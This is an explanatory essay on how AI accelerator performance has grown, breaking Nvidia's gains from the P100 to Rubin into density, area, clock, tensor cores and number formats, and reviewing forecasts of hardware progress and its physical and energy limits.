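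Even that figure describes peak speed, which real programs rarely reach. The ratings assume a boost clock that the chip can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot. Part of the early growth also comes from a change of number format. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the chips' 32-bit speed for those years. The top speed in the data rises from 0.35 to 2,250 trillion operations per second, or 12.7 doublings, about one of which came from the switch to 16 bits. The prices are less reliable than the speeds, because large customers negotiate their own and about a third of the chips had no usable price.

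Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its main memory, has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. This matters most when a language model generates text, because it produces one token, or fragment of a word, at a time and uses each of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) only about once per token. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 could perform about 29 multiplications in the time it took to read one 16-bit weight, while its 2026 chip, Rubin, can perform about 400 in the time it takes to read a 4-bit weight. To keep Rubin's arithmetic units busy, an operator has to process about 400 tokens together, for example by serving many users at once.

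*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, reports slower growth. In its data on more than 170 AI chips, including some that are not GPUs, 16-bit speed grew 36 percent a year. Over a decade, that multiplies speed by 22, compared with 127 at 62 percent a year.

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Epoch's data include many chips that few people use for AI. Epoch also treats ordinary arithmetic units and specialised matrix units as separate series, so the jump from one to the other does not appear in the trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues join the two series because both kinds of unit compete for the same space on the chip.

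Both choices are defensible, because the faster rate describes what a buyer of Nvidia's data-centre chips got, while the slower one is closer to what the industry achieved without a new kind of circuit. The gap is smaller per dollar, at 41 percent a year against 30, and for 32-bit numbers it nearly disappears, at 31 percent against 30. In an earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33 percent a year. For the GPUs that researchers used in machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, but there were only 26 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

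"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives a much higher figure. His 2024 version compares 19 trillion operations per second in 2016 with 20,000 trillion in 2024, a gain of about 138 percent a year. But the first figure is for 16-bit numbers and the second is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Shorter numbers account for a factor of 4 and sparsity for a factor of 2. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84 percent a year.

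### Ten doublings from the P100 to Rubin

The speed of a chip is the product of five factors:

speed = density × silicon area × clock × operations per transistor per cycle × gain from the number format

The first four give the speed at 16 bits. The last is the chip's speed at its shortest supported floating-point format divided by its speed at 16 bits.

The P100 is a good starting point because it was Nvidia's first data-centre chip with 16-bit hardware. It has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, according to Nvidia's specifications. Rubin is the newest generation on sale, and it brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia says Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies, or pieces of silicon, each about as large as a printing machine can expose at once. That is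 around 800 square millimetres each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. The speeds for Rubin come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* and exclude sparsity.

| | P100 (2016) | Rubin (2026) | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density (millions per mm²) | 25 | 210 | 8.4 | 3.1 | 29% |
| Silicon area (mm²) | 610 | about 1,600 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 13% |
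| Clock (GHz) | 1.48 | 2.38 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 6% |
| 16-bit operations per million transistors per cycle | 0.94 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 23% |
| Gain from number format | 1 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 3.1 | 29% |
| Speed (trillion operations per second) | 21.2 | 35,000 | 1,650 | 10.7 | 100% |

Density accounted for 3.1 of the 10.7 doublings, or 29 percent. With precision fixed at 16 bits, there were 7.6 doublings, and density accounted for 41 percent of them.

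The die area is approximate, but the result depends little on it. If each of Rubin's dies measured 850 square millimetres, density's share would fall from 29 to 28 percent. Rubin also has separate small chips for input and output, and if Nvidia's transistor count includes them, the main dies are slightly less dense than the table shows.

Transistor density grew 24 percent a year over the decade, doubling every 3.3 years. The node names fell from 16 nm to 3 nm. If these names were actual lengths, density would have risen 28-fold.

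The number of transistors per package rose 22-fold, or 36 percent a year, which equals Rahman's growth rate for 16-bit speed. The match is partly coincidental, since his data cover other chips and years, but it is consistent with the view that his method leaves out most of the gain from specialised units. Liang estimates that a single AI chip can improve 1,000- to 10,000-fold in a decade, compared with about 100-fold for ordinary processors. Nvidia's chips reached the bottom of that range only with the help of number formats that use fewer bits.

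### What replaced the shrink

Repeating the calculation for each generation shows that progress was uneven. The figures for the chips between the P100 and Rubin come from Nvidia's specifications, except for Blackwell's area, which assumes two dies of 800 square millimetres. Silicon Wire's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* lists 80 billion transistors for the H100 and 208 billion for Blackwell.

| Step | Density | Area | Clock | 16-bit operations per transistor per cycle | Number format | Total |
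|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 (2017) | 1.03 | 1.34 | 1.03 | 4.1 | 1 | 5.9 |
| V100 to A100 (2020) | 2.53 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A100 to H100 (2022) | 1.50 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 1.66 | 2 | 6.3 |
| H100 to Blackwell (2024) | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 2 | 5.1 |
| Blackwell to Rubin (2026) | 1.62 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 2.19 | 3.5 |

The V100 is the clearest case of progress without shrinking transistors. TSMC made it on a 12 nm process, a revision of the 16 nm process used for the P100, and transistor density rose by only 3 percent. The V100 was still 5.9 times as fast as the P100. It was a third larger, but most of the gain came from tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply small matrices.

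A tensor core in the V100 multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added the result to a third, performing 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. An ordinary arithmetic unit needs a separate instruction for each small step and must fetch its inputs each time. The tensor core needed only one instruction for the whole block and used each input four times, so it used far fewer transistors for everything other than arithmetic. Density contributed 2 percent of the doublings in this step, and more operations per transistor contributed 80 percent.

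The A100 was the opposite case. It moved to 7 nm, and the rise in density was slightly larger than the rise in speed.

For Blackwell, Nvidia again kept nearly the same process, moving from TSMC's 4N to the revised 4NP. This time it made up for the lack of smaller transistors mainly by adding a second die. Each die also held 104 billion transistors instead of 80 billion, perhaps because it had a different mix of circuits. The chip did slightly fewer 16-bit operations per transistor than the H100, so its 2.5-fold gain at 16 bits came from its additional transistors. The rest of the fivefold gain in the table came from halving the shortest number format from 8 bits to 4.

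The B300, a revision of Blackwell, kept the 4NP process and the two dies, but Chu and colleagues report that it was 50 percent faster at 4-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* explains that Nvidia removed circuits for more precise arithmetic and used the space for 4-bit units.

Rubin then moved to a 3 nm process. Chu and colleagues break down its 3.5-fold gain over Blackwell at 4 bits as follows: it has 224 processing blocks instead of 160, each block does twice as many operations per cycle, and the clock is 25 percent faster (1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5). The doubling applies only to 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. At 16 bits, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell and has 1.6 times as many transistors.

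The extra blocks and the faster clock alone should have made it 1.75 times as fast at 16 bits, so Nvidia probably rounded the speed down or assumed a lower clock. Using 1.75 would move only about one percentage point of the overall gain from number formats to operations per transistor.

### Number formats run out of bits

Multiplying two m-digit numbers by hand takes m² small products, one for each pair of digits. A binary multiplier likewise uses a grid of m² cells. A 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant binary digits and a 4-bit one has 2, because the other bits store the sign and the position of the point. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers therefore shrinks the grid from 121 cells to 4.

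Speed rises less than 30-fold because the chip also needs adders, wires and storage, which shrink less. As a rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, and the same memory bandwidth delivers twice as many numbers. Going from 16 bits to 4 should therefore make a chip 4 times as fast. Rubin is 8.75 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16 because Nvidia also gave the shorter formats a larger share of the chip.

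Four bits allow only 16 different patterns, so engineers make these numbers usable by having small groups of them share a scaling factor. Two more halvings would reach a single bit. Even if neural networks could work with one-bit numbers, shorter formats could supply at most about two more doublings under the usual rule of one doubling per halving, compared with 3.1 in the past decade. Users who need 16-bit precision do not benefit from shorter formats.

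There is also a limit to how much chip space Nvidia can take from more precise arithmetic. Scientific simulations often use 64-bit numbers, for which the H100 reached 67 trillion operations per second. Rubin reaches 33 trillion, despite having four times as many transistors. Once Nvidia has cut the 64-bit units to a minimum, it can't free any more of their space for less precise arithmetic.

Tensor cores were a step of the same kind. Nvidia has enlarged them since, but no later generation came close to the V100's fourfold gain in 16-bit operations per transistor, and that ratio fell in the last two. Competitors could also add similar units. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in 16-bit operations in 2017. AMD added matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's.

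### Larger packages cost power

Adding silicon is easier to repeat. A single die cannot exceed the area that the lithography machine exposes at once, but a package can hold several dies. Nvidia put two GPUs on one board in 2012, but the link between them was slow. Blackwell's two dies have a link fast enough for software to treat them as one chip.

Large dies are more likely to contain defects, so designers include spare parts to keep a die usable when a few parts are faulty. For example, the full H100 design has 18,432 32-bit arithmetic units, but Nvidia sells it with at most 16,896 switched on.

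Unlike shrinking transistors, adding a second identical die doesn't reduce the energy per operation, because it doubles both the work done and the power used. The P100 was rated at 300 watts, and Chu and colleagues give up to 2,300 for Rubin. Over the decade between the two chips, 16-bit speed rose 189-fold, but speed per watt rose only about 25-fold. Denser dies also run hotter because supply voltage has stayed nearly constant. Rated power per square millimetre of the main dies rose from 0.5 to 1.4 watts, although some of Rubin's power goes to its memory. SemiAnalysis considered more than 1 watt per square millimetre infeasible for the Rubin CPX, a related single-die chip.

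Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of each year's fastest chip also grew 23 percent a year, so part of the progress in speed per chip reflects customers buying a bigger product. Making the product bigger still is technically difficult. Nvidia reportedly cancelled a planned package with four dies because of technical problems (HWCooling).

### Room left in packaging and design

Silicon is still a small part of an AI chip's cost. At the reported $27,000 for an N3P wafer, 1,600 square millimetres of silicon cost about $610, before allowing for defects and wasted edges. The most expensive chip in the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues cost $55,000. A manufacturer could therefore afford far more silicon per package, if it can also supply the memory, power and cooling. Notebookcheck reports that the package is already growing, from 3.3 times the largest printable area for Blackwell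 to 4 times for Rubin.

A system's performance can also grow faster than its transistor count. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared racks of 72 Rubin chips with racks of 72 Blackwell chips, using the language model DeepSeek R1. The Rubin racks did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt and 5 times as much per dollar, with only 1.6 times as many transistors per GPU. The tests used engineering samples and only one model, and further software work could widen the gap.

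Some of that gain probably comes from sources that will run out, since Rubin is 3.5 times as fast at 4 bits. But its memory bandwidth also rose about 2.8-fold, which helps most when a model is generating text. Nvidia also describes changes that do not affect peak speed. For instance, one step of a calculation on Rubin can start as soon as the first pieces of its input are ready, so the arithmetic units spend less time idle.

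Most programs use only part of a chip's peak speed, so improvements of this kind could continue for years, but only until programs reach that peak. Better scheduling and faster memory can make a program that runs at 40 percent of the peak at most 2.5 times as fast, and further gains require a higher peak. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the peak will keep rising at its recent rate, because they regard shorter numbers and multiple dies as short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns.

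## From the exponent to forecasts of hardware progress

Shrinking transistors takes research, and so does redesigning the chips that use them. Some forecasters therefore predict hardware progress from the growth of research effort instead of extending a trend in speed. They need to know how much effort it takes to shrink transistors and how much extra computing smaller transistors provide. The effective exponent describes only the extra computing, but its value can determine whether a forecast shows progress speeding up or slowing down.

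### The research behind Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared the growth in transistors per chip since 1971 with the growth in the research behind it. They assumed that Moore's law held exactly, with the number of transistors doubling every two years. They expressed this as a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year, which is equivalent to an annual increase of 41 percent.

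To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. They divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the spending went to semiconductors.

By this measure, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 percent a year. A stricter count of relevant research gives an 8-fold rise, and a broader count gives a 26-fold rise. Intel's effort rose 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

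Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives 5.1 doublings of transistors per doubling of effort. Each time the number of transistors on a chip doubled, the industry needed about 14 percent more effort to keep up the same pace. These diminishing returns are mild. The figures in Bloom and colleagues imply that for the whole American economy, effort had to rise about tenfold for each doubling of productivity. Research productivity in semiconductors still fell a lot, because the increases in effort compounded over more than 20 doublings.

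### AI researchers on better chips

Carl Shulman concluded that progress would speed up if AI systems could do the work of chip researchers, although the 18-fold rise is often taken as a sign that progress will soon end. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with the podcaster Patel, he put the historical return at four to five doublings of computing per doubling of labour. Twice as much computing could run twice as many of these AI systems, so each doubling of computing would supply far more new labour than the next doubling required.

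The growth model that Bloom and colleagues use makes it possible to work out how fast. Let C be the amount of computing that a given budget buys, S the research effort and g the growth rate of C:

g = a · S / C^β

Here a is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder. It is the inverse of the return, so a return of 5.1 gives a β of about 0.2. With human researchers, S grows slowly and g stays roughly constant. If AI systems do all the research, S grows in proportion to C, and so

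g ∝ C^(1 − β) = C^0.8

Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.8), or 0.57, times as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the second takes 14 months and the third takes 8. Infinitely many doublings would take less than five years in total, which is impossible, so something other than labour must eventually limit the process.

Shulman accepts this, saying that any input the AI systems cannot supply would become a bottleneck. He also expects software to matter more than chips in the early stages, because a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards, while better software can run immediately on every existing chip.

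Doubling the number of researchers may also produce less than twice as many ideas, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues tested a version in which the number of ideas grows as research effort to the power 0.75. In that version, each doubling of computing would take about 0.66 times as long as the one before, so progress would still accelerate, but less sharply.

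### Separating the square from the research

The return of 5.1 already includes the quadratic gain. If all the growth in transistor count came from shrinking, 5.1 doublings correspond to 2.6 halvings of length, so each halving required about 31 percent more effort.

Halving every length multiplies computing by 2^p, where p is the effective exponent. In Shulman's feedback loop, where AIs do the research, it also multiplies the available labour by 2^p. Progress accelerates if 2^p is greater than 1.31, which requires p to be greater than 0.39. Below that, each doubling takes longer than the last.

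The table applies the same 2.6 halvings to exponents from earlier periods:

| What the shrink improves | Exponent | Doublings per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per area under Dennard's rules | 3 | 7.7 |
| Transistors per area | 2 | 5.1 |
| Transistors per dollar, 1983–98 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Computation per area at fixed power, after 2004 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Computation per area at fixed power and voltage | 1 | 2.6 |
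| Break-even | 0.39 | 1 |
| Transistors per dollar, N5 to N3E | −0.3 | −0.8 |

On these figures, losing Dennard scaling would weaken the feedback loop but not stop it. Rising wafer prices would weaken it more. Shulman's argument depends on how much computing a budget buys, and if shrinking raises the price of a transistor, it doesn't provide extra researchers by letting the same budget buy more transistors.

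The break-even point depends on how effort is measured. It would be 0.27 if effort rose 8-fold and 0.43 if effort rose 26-fold. Larger chips and better layouts also contributed to the historical growth, so researchers probably achieved fewer than 2.6 halvings of length per doubling of effort.

The most doubtful assumption is that each halving of length keeps requiring the same growth in effort. By TSMC's stated figures, chip density rises 1.79-fold in the eight years from N5 to A14, equivalent to lengths falling by only a quarter. If research effort continues to grow 6.8 percent a year, it will rise 1.7-fold over the same period. At that rate, halving every length would take 3.7 times as much effort instead of 1.31 times, and the break-even exponent would be 1.87. An exponent of 2 would then barely keep the feedback loop going, and an exponent of 1.4 would not.

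Nobody has published a comparable measure of effort for these years, so the 3.7 is only an illustration. Shulman thought the growth of inputs had slowed. If effort grows half as fast, the break-even exponent is 0.93. Either way, the rising cost of each shrink could weaken the feedback loop as much as a lower exponent would.

The speed per dollar of AI chips kept doubling about every two years even as growth in transistor density slowed. That is the same pace Bloom and colleagues assumed for transistors, so the return for AI computing may still be close to the historical one. Shulman estimated that it was "a bit lower now". But much of the recent gain came from tensor cores and shorter number formats, which cannot keep contributing at the same rate.

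### Why chips improve faster than engines

If the exponent multiplies the benefit of research, technologies with larger exponents should improve faster. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, built a model around this idea. They assume that inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, so the pool of ideas grows exponentially and every industry can draw on it. Industries improve at different rates because they differ in two ways:

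K_J = A_J · K / d_J

K is the growth rate of the pool of ideas, and K_J is the rate at which technology J improves. A_J is the absolute value of the exponent that links the technology's performance to its main design variable. The interaction parameter d_J is the number of components that a change to one component affects, including the component itself. A high d_J slows progress because improving one component often causes problems in others.

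Blast furnaces have an exponent of about 1. A furnace's capacity grows with its volume, the cube of its size, while its cost grows roughly with its surface area, the square of its size, so capacity per dollar grows in proportion to size. In practice, doubling a furnace's capacity raises its cost by about 60 percent, so capacity per dollar rises 1.25-fold while the furnace becomes 1.26 times larger in each dimension. The exponent for a combustion engine's power per unit of volume is at most about 1, because larger engines lose proportionally less heat.

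For chips, Basnet and Magee use an exponent of 3, the cube that Mead presented in 1968. That exponent no longer applies, because clocks stopped speeding up around 2004. If the exponent is 1.4 and everything else is unchanged, the model predicts that chips will improve less than half as fast.

Chips have improved about seven times faster than combustion engines. If their exponent is three times as large, differences in interaction must account for the remaining factor of about 2.3. That is plausible, since Basnet and Magee think d_J could range from 1 to about 6. But they also say that two technologies are too few for a rigorous test, which would need reliable exponents for at least ten.

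Basnet and Magee (2016) tested the other half of the model in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*. In the 100 most cited patents in each of 27 technologies, they counted six words that engineers tend to use when describing unwanted interactions, such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome". Technologies whose patents used these words less often improved faster, with a correlation of 0.56, so the word count accounts for about a third of the variation in improvement rates. The exponent may explain some of the rest, but they did not measure it.

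The model also fits the findings of Bloom and colleagues in one respect. Its steady exponential progress requires inventive effort to keep rising, because it depends on inventors attempting more combinations as the pool of ideas grows.

### A ceiling based on node names

Another kind of forecast starts from the smallest possible transistor and works backwards. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to predict when GPU speed would stop rising. The forecast covers arithmetic on 32-bit numbers and excludes tensor cores. Its model predicts speed from the number of cores and the "process size", which is the node name.

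The model extends both trends until they reach a limit. For process size, the hard limit is 0.7 nanometres, but shrinking can stop earlier in the model, usually at a size below 3 nanometres. For cores, the limit is the smallest number of transistors that can make a useful core. In the median forecast, shrinking ends in 2030 and speed stops rising in 2033. The plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

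Node names predicted speed well in the past, though partly by coincidence. The model's fitted growth rates together imply that speed grew as the shrink in the node name raised to the power 2.0, which matches the quadratic gain. The number of transistors on a GPU grew with an exponent of 1.8, partly because chips got larger. Epoch AI says the average chip area roughly doubled in a decade, so transistor density grew with an exponent of only about 1.3.

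The same report gives 4.76 years as the time for process size to halve and 3.23 years as the time for its square to halve. The second figure should be half the first, or 2.38 years. This error affects a side argument about the growth of chip area rather than the main forecast.

Using node names as lengths is a bigger problem. Epoch AI acknowledged that process size "seems to be a made-up term", but kept it because it had closely followed the smallest dimension of real transistors. Even a close correlation does not mean that a physical limit applies to the name. For example, *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node* (2026) concerns a node whose name, read as a length, would mean 0.2 nanometres, well below Epoch AI's limit.

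Treating node names as lengths also exaggerates the remaining gains. It implies an 18-fold rise in density from 3 nanometres to 0.7, whereas TSMC's stated gains in chip density from N3E to A14 amount to a factor of 1.38.

The physical limits that Epoch AI collected apply to particular parts of a transistor. One estimate puts the shortest practical silicon gate at about 3 nanometres. Another puts the thinnest practical layer of silicon dioxide under the gate at 1.3 nanometres, of which 0.6 allows for rough surfaces. Experimenters have made a fin only 0.6 nanometres wide. Density depends on the distance from one transistor to the next, which none of these figures determines. Suppose the gate is 15 nanometres long and the gate pitch is 48 nanometres. Shortening the gate to 3 nanometres while the contact and spacers stay the same reduces the pitch to 36 nanometres, so density rises by only a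 third.

Nvidia's Rubin allows an early check of the forecast. If each of its 224 processing blocks has 128 32-bit units, as the H100's blocks do, it can perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is already within the range Epoch AI gave for the plateau. But Rubin uses two dies to reach that speed, each only about a tenth faster than an H100 at 32-bit arithmetic.

Nvidia chose to use most of its new transistors for arithmetic with shorter numbers, so this does not confirm that 32-bit speed has reached a physical limit. Rubin reaches 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit matrix arithmetic, four times the top of the forecast range. The forecast may turn out roughly right for 32-bit speed, but that is no longer a good measure of AI computing performance.

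### How little energy an operation could use

Since power already limits how many transistors a chip can use, energy may matter more than size. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how efficient a chip built from today's kind of transistor could be. They considered 4-bit arithmetic because shorter numbers need less energy.

Ho and colleagues started from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A transistor that switched with so little energy would make constant errors, so a reliable one needs perhaps 10 to 100 times more. They used a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch.

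The next step is to count the transistors that switch in each operation. A simple 4-bit multiplier needs 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, or 368 transistors in total. Ho and colleagues reduced this to 300 to allow for a better design and assumed that a tenth of them switch in any one operation, which gives 30 switches. A practical chip also needs control circuits, so they allowed for up to 3,000. Combined with the range for energy per switch, this gives between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, with a geometric midpoint of 1.9 × 10¹⁶.

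Wires reduce that figure. Charging and discharging a wire takes an energy of

E = c · L · V²

where c is the wire's capacitance per unit of length, L is its length and V is the voltage. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and this has hardly changed in one or two decades. At 0.7 volts, sending a signal along one millimetre of wire takes about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules), which is comparable to the 150 that Ho and colleagues give for a whole 16-bit operation.

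At fixed voltage, shrinking transistors saves wire energy only by shortening the wires, so the saving is proportional to κ. Better insulating materials could reduce the wires' capacitance by at most a factor of about four, and many are too brittle for chip manufacturing.

Ho and colleagues put the combined limit from switching, wires and leakage at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. Rubin performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second using up to 2,300 watts, or 1.5 × 10¹³ per joule, so the limit is about 310 times higher. The gap looks larger than in 2023, probably because the earlier baseline was not a direct measurement of 4-bit arithmetic.

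Closing a gap of a factor of 310 would take 8.3 doublings. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the efficiency of GPUs at 32-bit arithmetic, and at that pace the gap would close in about 22 years. Shrinking alone would take much longer, because at fixed voltage it would need 17 shrinks by a factor of 1.4 each. The limit could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and it does not apply to reversible circuits, which would recover most of their switching energy but exist only as experiments.

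*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the limit much closer, at about 100 femtojoules per operation, and cites Ho and colleagues as one of its sources. But the limit in Ho and colleagues' paper works out at 0.2 femtojoules, 500 times lower. Rubin already uses 66 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, so 100 femtojoules cannot be the limit for arithmetic at every precision.

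Katti and colleagues make a stronger argument about moving data. Processors are separate from their main memory, and moving data between them takes time and energy. Packing the processor more densely does little to reduce either. They favour circuits that compute inside the memory, as neurons do, but they expect such chips to suit robots and sensors before data centres.

### Whether density keeps growing

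The main reason to expect continued growth is stacking. TSMC, imec and the international industry roadmap all forecast further gains after two-dimensional shrinking ends. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of carbon nanotube transistors, reports that the roadmap forecasts ordinary silicon transistors will reach their limits between about 2026 and 2028. Nanotubes are thin enough for a very short gate to control. Manufacturers can also add them at below 400 °C, which would make it possible to build transistors on top of finished wiring without damaging it. The low temperature may matter more for density, since a shorter gate alone does little to reduce the gate pitch.

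Epoch AI also cites a 2021 essay that argued for a further 20- to 100-fold rise in transistor density. The lower figure came from the roadmap of the time, which implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, compared with about 50 million on Nvidia's chips. The higher figure assumed that stacking transistors in layers would also succeed, with five layers providing the remaining factor of five if flat shrinking provided the first 20.

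Progress since then has been much slower than that roadmap implied. Rubin has about 210 million transistors per square millimetre, so reaching a billion would take another 4.8-fold increase. That would happen around 2033 at the 24 percent a year that Nvidia's chips averaged over the past decade, but not until about 2048 at the 7.6 percent implied by TSMC's stated chip gains. The roadmap's target date for an 8-nanometre half-pitch has also slipped from 2028 to 2033. In a review four years later, the essay's author admitted underestimating how much the stall in SRAM would matter.

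The finer pitches may have been delayed because they proved harder to make than the roadmap predicted, or because manufacturers needed them less once backside power and better cell layouts raised density in other ways. If manufacturers postponed the finer pitches by choice, those gains are still available. If they could not make them at a reasonable cost, the layout improvements have only hidden the slowdown, and most of them work only once.

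Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said for years that Moore's law is over. He has a commercial interest in the claim, because his company sells improvements in design, but the cost figures since N5 partly support him. Density gains appear to have slowed but not stopped. TSMC has announced gains through 2029, and stacked transistors already work in laboratories. It is too optimistic to forecast that density will double every two years, but there is no physical reason to assume that gains will stop when a node name reaches the size of an atom.
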